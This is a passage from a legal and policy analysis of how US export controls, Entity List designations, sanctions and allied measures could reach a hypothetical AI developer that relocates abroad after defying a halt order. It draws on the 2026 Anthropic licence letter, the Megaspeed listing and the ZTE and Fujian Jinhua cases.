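This also means Larkfield's 900 US-person employees could keep their jobs after a listing, but not after a freeze. But if Larkfield still had researchers in California, the code they wrote there would be subject to the EAR until someone published it. Sending that code to the listed parent would be an export to a listed party, so every routine update to the company's shared files could need a licence.

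### Chips that are already running, and chips for rent

An export licence governs the movement of a chip, so a listing has little effect on chips that have already arrived. The 30,000 chips in the host state would keep working, and Larkfield could use them to train a new model the day after the listing.

The controls have a larger gap for the 70,000 chips that Larkfield rents. Larkfield sends instructions over the internet and receives results, while the chips stay in the cloud company's building. BIS has long held that nothing is exported in this arrangement. In guidance that WilmerHale quotes, it wrote that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS repeated much the same view about cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says cloud companies have built their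 compliance systems on this position for nearly twenty years.

An American cloud company could probably keep renting computing power to Larkfield after BIS added it to the Entity List. A rule from November 2026 restricts some rented computing for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, but Larkfield is not based in one. The cloud company might still drop Larkfield to avoid a dispute with the government.

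If Larkfield trained a model on rented chips in Virginia, a listing could still interfere with how it used the model. The finished weights would be in the United States, and copying them to the host state could count as an export to a listed company. Larkfield could leave the weights in Virginia and serve its customers from there, but it would then depend on a data center that American officials can enter.

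BIS may have another way to reach the cloud companies. Its rules require US persons to get a licence before they "support" certain activities abroad, including the development of biological weapons and the military intelligence work of certain countries. The Institute for Law & AI calls the definition of support extremely broad because it includes any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist the activity. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular customer poses this risk. If officials had evidence that Larkfield's model was helping a foreign intelligence service, they could use such a letter to make Amazon or Microsoft stop serving Larkfield. They could not easily do so if their only complaint was that the model had become too powerful.

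The table compares a listing with a freeze of the kind OFAC could impose.

| What Larkfield has or wants | Entity List | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips from an American seller | Licence needed, and probably refused | Banned |
| New AI chips from a foreign dealer | Licence needed if the chips are subject to the EAR | Often outside the ban, if no US person or US bank takes part |
| 70,000 chips rented from US-owned clouds | Rental can probably continue | US companies must stop |
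| 30,000 chips in the host state | Keep running, but controlled parts need a licence | Keep running, without help from US persons |
| 900 US-person staff | May stay, with limits on the technology they pass on | Must stop work |
| $5 billion in US banks | Untouched | Frozen |

A freeze would at first do far more damage than a listing to a developer like Larkfield, which rents most of its computing from American companies. A listing would do more damage to a developer that owned its data centres abroad, banked outside the dollar system and needed new chips every year. Each measure works fairly well where the other is weak, although neither would stop the chips already in the host state from running.

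### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing the rental gap. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licenses for "remote access" and punish violations, as it can for exports. It defines the term as access by a foreign person, through the internet or a cloud service, to an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

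The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* mentions no country, although its supporters were thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. A departed developer's new parent company would be a foreign person like any other. If the bill became law, BIS could write a rule requiring cloud companies to get a licence before renting chips to Larkfield. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

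The Senate had still not passed the bill in mid-November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill has already become evidence in arguments about BIS's current powers. WilmerHale points out that BIS pushed for the bill, apparently because officials thought they needed a new law to regulate remote access. If BIS ordered Larkfield's cloud provider to cut off service under the present law, the provider could challenge the order by asking why BIS had sought a power it now claimed to have already.

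### Sending the weights abroad

Larkfield's move would itself involve exports, most importantly of its model weights. Copying the weights to a server in the host state is an export. Showing them to a foreign employee in California can also be one, because the EAR treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule does not apply to permanent residents.

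An export needs a licence only if a rule requires one for that item, destination or recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) briefly had a rule specifically for model weights. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced models to the BIS control list. According to King & Spalding, the control excluded models with public weights and models trained with fewer than 10^26 computational operations. An accompanying foreign direct product rule covered weights that a developer produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

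Under that last part, if Larkfield had trained a new model in the host state on American-designed chips, the new weights could have come under the EAR even if no American had worked on them. But companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights and the accompanying foreign direct product rule.

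Without that control, a developer that BIS had neither listed nor warned could probably send its weights to a friendly country without a licence. The timing of the government's action therefore matters more for weights than for chips. Once BIS had listed the parent, sending it unpublished weights from the United States would need a licence, but a listing a week after the transfer would leave a complete copy abroad.

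Officials who wanted to act sooner could write a new rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the control list has a holding category for technologies that BIS has not yet classified. Sending a letter to one company would be quicker than writing a rule.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

BIS had been sending "is informed" letters about AI chips for years. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell certain chips to China and Russia. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent its first such letter about an AI model.

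Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards. HSF Kramer (2026) report that the government had seen Fable 5 before release. Within days a company, reportedly Amazon, told officials it had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power.

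*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of the problem. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

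At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere, even its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

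The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

The government then relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of "trusted partners", including their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity.

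Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The legal technology company, whose staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the requirement about a week after the suit was filed.

### Whether using a model on a server is an export

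Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries.

Whether either ground supports the order depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Of the three possibilities Rozenshtein separates, the weights fit the export rules best, because they are something a person can send. But when a customer uses Claude over the internet, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone would have kept foreign employees from accessing them without affecting ordinary users.

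The government could instead have been controlling the model's answers. The EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that helped a foreign user build such software might therefore be an export. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off a Canadian lawyer who was summarising contracts, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

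The government's position was weakest on the third possibility, that access itself is the export. Mayer Brown note that this position contradicted the three advisory opinions on cloud software, which were still on BIS's website, and that the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act because BIS seemed to lack this power. They also found no precedent for using a regulation about a few countries' intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner.

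Others were less sure that the government was wrong. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the State Department and the White House, thought existing law probably provided ways to regulate access to a model, but told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that it was hard to judge without seeing the letter. Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on its face.

The shutdown worked even though the legal question was unresolved. Anthropic had its managers, offices and main business in the United States, and it obeyed the order within hours, although a court challenge might have succeeded months later.

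A similar letter would be highly effective against a developer that had not yet moved. If officials learned that Larkfield planned to leave, they could tell it that its weights now needed a licence for every destination. This would rely on the strongest of the three theories, because copying the weights to the host state would send something abroad. An employee who wilfully copied them without a licence could face up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as for breaking sanctions.

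The letter would be much weaker once the weights had arrived. American-made technology stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so BIS could still require a licence before Larkfield passed the old weights to another company, but Larkfield's foreign managers might ignore the requirement. A model trained from scratch in the host state would probably not be subject to the EAR, now that BIS has dropped its rule on foreign-made weights. If Larkfield trained the old weights further and released the result as a new model, lawyers could argue at length about how much of it was still American.

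## Acting against the companies and banks that serve the developer abroad

Larkfield's foreign managers might ignore a letter from the US government, but they cannot run a model without a building, electricity and a bank. The companies that supply these have other business to protect. If the host earned $100 million a month from Larkfield's 30,000 chips, US action would have to cost it more than that to give it a financial reason to drop Larkfield.

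### Four ways to reach a host

American officials could fine the host for involving Americans in its dealings with Larkfield, freeze the host's own property, threaten its banks, or stop it from buying chips.

The United States can fine a company for causing a US person to break sanctions only if the company's dealings have an American link. The host could be fined if it billed Larkfield in dollars and a US bank handled the payment, or if it sent an American contractor to repair Larkfield's servers. The maximum civil penalty for a single $100 million payment would be $200 million.

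OFAC has used this power against foreign companies for years. In 2017 CSE Global, a Singapore engineering group, and one of its subsidiaries agreed to pay $12 million because the subsidiary had paid suppliers on Iranian projects from a dollar account in Singapore. In the largest recent case, Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange founded abroad, settled with OFAC in 2023 for $969 million. Chambers reports that Binance had knowingly matched trades between users in sanctioned places and in the United States, and that it had to accept an outside compliance monitor for five years. Larkfield's host could avoid much of this risk by billing in euros and keeping Americans away from the contract.

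Those precautions would not protect the host from designation for material support. OFAC could block a foreign company for supplying Larkfield with goods or services, even if no American took part, but only if it had already blocked Larkfield under an order with the usual clause on material support. The host would therefore not face this risk if Larkfield were only on the Entity List.

The Cuba order that President Trump signed on 1 May 2026 has a broad clause of this kind. According to Holland & Knight's *New IEEPA Executive Order Expands Cuba Sanctions Risks* (2026), officials can list foreigners who materially assist, own or control a blocked person. An AI order with the same wording would let them list Larkfield's main foreign investor as well as its host. On 7 May the State Department used the Cuba order to list GAESA, a conglomerate owned by the Cuban armed forces. The United States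 had already blocked GAESA, so the listing mainly increased the risk of sanctions for its foreign partners.

The Cuba order also exposes foreign banks to sanctions. If a foreign bank handles a significant transaction for someone listed under the order, the Treasury can restrict or close that bank's accounts at American banks, or block the bank itself in serious cases. Holland & Knight says this applies even if the bank did not know whom it was serving. The President can close the accounts without having authority over the foreign bank, because the instruction goes to the American bank that holds them. But this power has to be written into a sanctions order, and many sanctions programmes lack it.

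The Cuba order does not define "significant". Under other programmes OFAC has considered the size, number and frequency of the transactions, what the managers knew, whether anyone used deception, how closely the transactions were connected to the sanctioned activity, and the harm to American interests. Most of these factors would count against a foreign bank that moved $100 million a month from Larkfield to its host, but probably not against one that processed a single employee's rent.

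OFAC gave GAESA's foreign partners until 5 June, about four weeks, to end their dealings. It has long held that foreigners do not risk secondary sanctions for doing what a US person would be allowed to do. If officials imposed a freeze on Larkfield but licensed American companies to keep its existing customers online, foreign hosts and banks could rely on the same licence. The licence would therefore have to exclude training explicitly.

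The government first used the emergency behind the Cuba order to impose tariffs meant to deter oil sales to Cuba. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, it revoked the tariffs but kept the emergency in place, and then used it to threaten banks. A President who wanted to punish the state that took Larkfield in could likewise threaten banks instead of imposing tariffs.

BIS could instead put the host on the Entity List, even if Larkfield were not on any list. To meet the standard for listing, it would presumably argue that powering a dangerous training run was contrary to US national security. The host would then struggle to buy new chips for any of its customers, which might be worse than a fine for a company that rents out the latest chips.

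Suppliers outside the United States also have reason to comply with such a listing. In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty for selling Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The sensors had ordinary consumer uses, and Bosch had reported the sales itself. It was liable because the foreign direct product rule brought its goods under American export law.

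### Megaspeed

The closest example of the United States blacklisting a host is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing in Southeast Asia. It grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Megaspeed rented much of this equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

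American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of diverting restricted chips to China. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025. In May the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to a joint Commerce and Justice statement reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia therefore stopped supplying Megaspeed 17 months before the US government blacklisted it.

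*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents worked on the Megaspeed case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department had not charged it when BIS listed it.

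In late October 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. After weeks of political pressure, BIS listed seven companies on 23 November, including Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, and by default it will refuse licences to supply them. Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary a mistake, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

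Chris McGuire, the former White House official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia's AI chips. A Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and the entries lacked footnote 4, the supercomputing footnote that extends American controls to more foreign-made goods. BIS rejected this reading. Its spokesman Thomas Wackman says in Gulf News' *Commerce Department adds Singapore firm and six others to entity list* that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

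BIS appears to be right about the most powerful chips, because the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule covers them even when a listing has no footnote. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reaches the same conclusion, but says Megaspeed might still be able to buy some foreign-made networking chips, weaker AI processors and other data-centre equipment. McGuire thought BIS could have left out the footnote by mistake or on purpose. If BIS listed Larkfield's host the same way, the host would lose access to new AI chips but might still be able to maintain much of the data centre around its existing chips.

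Other companies acted before the legal question was settled. Megaspeed rented space from larger data-centre companies, and one of them, Bridge Data Centres, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, nine months before the listing. American banks that had lent money for those buildings tightened the wording of their loan documents. The day after the listing, another landlord, DayOne, began telling its lenders that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit, within 90 days, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts of capacity. DayOne hoped to sell shares in the United States, and people familiar with its plans said it would have to cut every link to Megaspeed before investors would reconsider.

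The Malaysian government went further than American law required. An Entity List designation does not bar landlords from renting floor space to a listed company. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia nevertheless arranged for officials to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies. It had strong commercial reasons. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and that the United States was the largest foreign investor.

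Larkfield's host might get similar treatment from its lenders and landlord. But a government that had invited Larkfield would be less likely to help Washington than one trying to avoid a reputation for smuggling. A large training run could also easily finish in less than the two years that officials spent on Megaspeed, although they could list a host faster if they only had to show that it was supplying Larkfield openly.

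### The data-centre rule of November 2026

Megaspeed's business depended on Chinese companies being able to rent chips they could not buy. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides a large amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If Larkfield's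 30,000 chips were H100s, their computing power would be about 40 times the threshold.

The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a "transfer" of the chips, even though they don't move. A data centre that starts serving a large Chinese customer therefore needs authorisation, whether or not it imported the chips itself. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

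Private companies do most of the checking. If a data centre cannot or will not give a supplier enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is forbidden. BIS adds together data centres that share their computing, so splitting the work between several buildings does not avoid the rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to ask customers for the information they now need.

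**A developer that moved its headquarters to an allied state would normally fall outside this rule.** France, for example, is not under an arms embargo, so a French host could rent any number of chips to French Larkfield. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not ban American chips for data centres in allied countries. The rule contains no test for where a developer was previously based, whether it defied a halt order or how dangerous its model is.

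Larkfield's choice of customers could still bring its host under the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says the rule covers computing rented to a company from an unrestricted country if that company trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If Larkfield lost its American customers and took on Chinese ones, a French host might need an American licence to keep serving it.

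The table shows how the rule would apply in several cases, assuming BIS has not listed anyone and the computing is above the threshold.

| Larkfield's position | Does the data-centre rule apply? | Do new AI chips for its host need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and host in France, no Chinese business | No | Usually not |
| Headquarters and host in France, models supplied to a Chinese company | Probably | Yes, if the rule applies |
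| Headquarters and host in France, Chinese ultimate parent | Yes | Yes |
| Headquarters and host in Singapore, no Chinese business | No | Yes, unless the host has a US parent |
| Headquarters in China, host in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |

The Singapore row reflects the separate licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Officials could use this power to pressure whichever state took Larkfield in. They would have to say that chips there might reach forbidden users, which would be hard to argue honestly if the only complaint against the country was that it hosted an American company.

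Being added to that group can be costly. Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia soon after the rule took effect, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Officials had published no instructions for local operators who needed a licence, and shares in the data-centre company YTL Power fell 10.4 percent in a day. American cloud companies in Malaysia kept their exemption. If a state hosted Larkfield, its own companies might therefore lose business to American ones.

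BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists the possible responses, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and Entity List designations for the foreigners involved. A state that only declined to enforce a halt order would not obviously be tolerating such evasion.

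BIS could extend the rule to Larkfield with a short amendment adding companies on the Entity List to the customers that a data centre may not serve without a licence. Every host that wanted American-designed chips would then have to treat Larkfield, once listed, as it now treats a Chinese company. The change would reach hosts in allied states without freezing anyone's property.

The legal basis for such an amendment is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the November rule itself appears to regulate a service provided by foreigners, despite BIS's earlier position on cloud computing. BIS can answer that it is controlling the use of American-designed chips, not the service. That answer is stronger for chips sold after the rule took effect. National Law Review explains that sellers must now warn buyers that a later change of use may need permission. A host that bought its chips years ago could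 fairly object that nobody told it about this condition.

### Sanctioned web hosts

The United States has also sanctioned companies that rented servers to criminals. On 11 February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian web host that had rented servers to users of the LockBit ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. OFAC blocked the company and two of the Russians who ran it. Britain also listed a British company that it described as a front for Zservers. That month Dutch police took 127 of Zservers' machines in Amsterdam offline.

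OFAC listed another Russian host, Aeza Group, on 1 July 2025, along with several managers and affiliated companies. It said that Aeza had served ransomware groups, an online drug market and criminals who steal passwords. According to the Treasury, Aeza's managers responded by rebranding and moving some of its infrastructure to a company registered in Britain under another name. In November 2025, after Aeza had kept some of its service going this way for more than four months, OFAC listed the British company too, along with firms in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it said had helped.

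The Zservers and Aeza cases suggest that a sanctions listing works best when a state with access to the machines also acts. Dutch police took Zservers' computers in Amsterdam offline, which American sanctions could not have done. Much of Aeza's business was in Russia, where nobody had to obey OFAC.

A host for Larkfield would find it much harder to escape a listing by changing its name. A criminal may need only a few servers, which can be replaced within days. Larkfield's 30,000 chips would draw tens of megawatts of power, and moving them would take months. Officials would know where the building was and could list whichever company took over the lease. Running a finished model for a small number of customers would take far fewer chips, so Larkfield could move that work between hosts more easily.

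### European law against compliance

The host state could try to protect Larkfield's suppliers by forbidding them to comply with American sanctions. The European Union has had a law of this kind, known as the blocking statute, since 1996. It prohibits EU companies from complying with the American sanctions laws listed in its annex. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and a company that suffers losses because of them can sue whoever caused the losses. The European Commission can exempt a company that would suffer serious harm by not complying with the American laws.

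The law faced its main test in 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored secondary sanctions. The EU added the relevant American laws to the annex that August, but large companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total had already explained that it could not take the risk of American sanctions, because American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and Americans held more than 30 percent of its shares. It had spent less than €40 million on its Iranian gas project, so leaving would cost it much less than sanctions could.

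France, Germany and Britain also created a company called INSTEX in 2019 to let European firms trade with Iran without moving money between Europe and Iran. It completed one transaction, an export of medical goods in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. They blamed Iran for obstructing it, but few European companies had wanted to risk their American business by using it.

A case from the same period is closer to Larkfield's position because it concerned a technology supplier. In November 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank that the United States had just put back on its sanctions list. Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued under the blocking statute, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the statute required.

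The Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it acted to comply with the American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a court can declare the termination void, but must consider whether doing so would harm the company out of proportion to the statute's aim, and whether the company had asked the Commission for an exemption. A European host that dropped Larkfield could therefore be sued, but it would have a reasonable defence if most of its business depended on American chips.

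The statute would not apply to Larkfield automatically. Its annex covers only particular American laws on Cuba and Iran, not the general export rules. The Commission would have to add the new American order, and the European Parliament and the member states would then normally have two months to object, as they had in 2018. During those two months, a host could drop Larkfield without breaking the statute. Nicolas Guillou, the French judge under American sanctions, has urged the EU to use the statute to protect the International Criminal Court.

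Even a quick amendment would not replace the American goods and services the host could lose. The EU can order a data centre to keep its contract with Larkfield, but it cannot make Nvidia sell the data centre more chips or make an American bank clear its payments. A blocking law would be most useful to a host that bought little from the United States, and such a host would also be least exposed to American pressure.

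### Chinese counter-sanctions

China's rules are more threatening because China can offer or withdraw access to its market. In January 2021 its Ministry of Commerce gave itself the power to forbid compliance with foreign laws that improperly restrict Chinese companies' dealings with other countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, prohibits organisations and individuals from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and allows those harmed to sue in Chinese courts. Regulations issued in March 2025 give more detail on the procedures and the possible countermeasures, which include limits on trade, investment and data transfers.

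These laws would do little for a developer in France. But if Larkfield set up its new parent company in China, the parent would probably count as a Chinese organisation. A bank with branches in both New York and Shanghai could then break Chinese law by closing Larkfield's account, or lose its American accounts by keeping it open. The bank would face the same conflict if Larkfield were based elsewhere and OFAC listed a Chinese host for serving it.

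China has shown it will punish companies from other countries for siding with Washington. In October 2025 it banned dealings with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, saying they had helped a US government investigation into Chinese shipping. It suspended the ban a month later as part of the trade truce. A foreign host with large Chinese customers might therefore fear China as much as the United States. However, few developers leaving the United States are likely to turn to China for protection. Moving to China would also bring Larkfield's hosts under the data-centre rule.

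### What allies would need in order to join

American pressure would be much harder to resist if Europe took part. A host in France could stop using dollars, but it could not easily do without euros or European suppliers. Britain and the EU can both freeze assets, but each would have to follow its own procedures before adopting an American list.

Britain would act under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018. Ministers can create a new sanctions regime by regulation for purposes that include national security and foreign policy, so they would not need to declare an emergency or show that the threat came from abroad. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within 28 days, not counting its longer breaks. To sanction Larkfield, ministers would need reasonable grounds to suspect that it had done something the regulations covered. That could include defying an ally's halt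 order, although Parliament might ask why the activity was not also illegal in Britain.

Since 2022 Britain has had a faster procedure for matching its allies' sanctions. If the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia has already listed someone under similar sanctions, a minister can list the same person for 56 days without first meeting the usual test, and can extend this once for another 56. After that, the government must show that the listing meets the usual test or drop it. Britain would still need regulations that covered Larkfield, because its existing cyber sanctions concern harmful cyber activity and would fit the company no better than the American ones do.

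The EU's main obstacle is that all 27 governments must agree, both to create a sanctions regime and to put a name on its list. If Larkfield had moved to an EU country, that country could veto the proposal. So could any government that hoped to attract the next developer, such as Austria, which has already suggested offering Anthropic a home in Europe.

The EU would also have to defend its decision in court. A listed company is entitled to know why it was listed, and the EU courts can annul a listing that lacks enough evidence. They have done so many times, including when governments relied on intelligence they would not disclose. If the evidence against Larkfield consisted mainly of secret American test results, the United States would have to share them in a form that an EU court could use.

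An individual European government could act more quickly through export licences. EU law lets a member state control exports of additional items on public security grounds, and the Netherlands used this power in 2023 to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines. A similar measure could stop a Dutch supplier from sending equipment to Larkfield in Singapore. It would be far less useful if Larkfield had moved to France, because most controlled goods need no licence to move between EU countries.

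Allies joined the Zservers sanctions because ransomware had harmed victims in all three countries and was already a crime in each. They would have less reason to join sanctions over a halt order if their own laws allowed the work that the United States had stopped. They might share the American concern about the model, but they would also have to decide whether to close a company that had just brought them jobs and investment.

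## What happened to companies that were sanctioned or blacklisted

US export restrictions brought one large company to a halt in 24 days. Another large company now sells almost as much as it did before the United States cut off its chip supply. Neither was an AI developer that had left the United States, but Larkfield can learn from what decided each outcome, such as how easily the company could replace an American supplier or what it could offer in return for having the restrictions lifted.

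### ZTE and Fujian Jinhua

In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, settled a case over shipments of American equipment to Iran and North Korea. It agreed to penalties of $892 million and accepted a suspended "denial order". Such an order forbids anyone to supply the company with goods subject to the EAR, with almost no prospect of a licence, so it is stricter than an Entity List designation.

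BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018. The Commerce Department (2018) said ZTE had falsely claimed to be disciplining the employees responsible for the violations, and had instead paid them bonuses. On 9 May ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased. According to *ZTE announces its major operating activities have ceased* (2018), it still had enough cash to meet its commercial obligations, so it did not stop for lack of money.

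Fortune (2017) had reported a year earlier that American companies supplied only 25 to 30 percent of ZTE's components, worth about $2.6 billion a year. But a phone cannot ship without a processor, and many of ZTE's came from Qualcomm, an American company. ZTE also bought from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, but not enough to replace Qualcomm's supply, and it began withdrawing its phones even from Chinese shops.

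Four days after the filing, President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. Thompson Hine (2018), a law firm, says he did so against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. Under the June settlement, ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. It replaced its whole board and senior leadership, and accepted a compliance team selected by BIS for a ten-year term. BIS lifted the order on 13 July, 89 days after activating it.

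ZTE recovered quickly. *Despite a $1 billion loss ZTE is seeing light* reports that its 2018 revenue fell 21.4 percent, to 85.5 billion yuan, but that it was profitable again in the third quarter. ZTE attributed its net loss of 6.98 billion yuan mainly to the penalty, which was almost as large as the net loss, and to losses from the ban.

The United States still has leverage over ZTE, because BIS can reactivate the denial order until 2028. *China's ZTE May Pay $1 Billion on US Foreign Bribery Charges* reports that in late 2025 the Commerce Department was reviewing whether alleged foreign bribery had violated the 2018 agreement. ZTE was still buying chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD, so a new ban would hurt it again.

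Like ZTE, Larkfield would depend on a few American products that it could not replace in a month, but it would have much less to bargain with. Washington let ZTE go on making phones in return for money, new managers and inspectors. Larkfield could probably settle only by accepting limits on the work it had moved abroad to continue. China's president also spoke up for ZTE, during trade talks in which each government wanted something from the other. A small host state might have less to offer Washington.

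Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker, did not get a settlement. The Chinese government and Fujian province had founded it in 2016 with about $5.6 billion, and by late 2018 its factory was nearly complete and had begun trial production, according to the South China Morning Post. BIS put the company on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. The Commerce Department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) said the new factory, which probably used American technology, threatened the long-term viability of American memory makers. The Justice Department also charged Jinhua with conspiring to obtain trade secrets from Micron, one of those American companies.

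Jinhua depended on its Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics (UMC), to develop the chips. UMC suspended that work within three days of the announcement (Caixin Global, 2018), and American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from the plant. In early 2019 Jinhua abandoned production of DRAM, the memory it was built to make, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. A US judge acquitted the company of the criminal charges in February 2024, but by then it had lost more than five years, and an acquittal does not remove a company from the Entity List.

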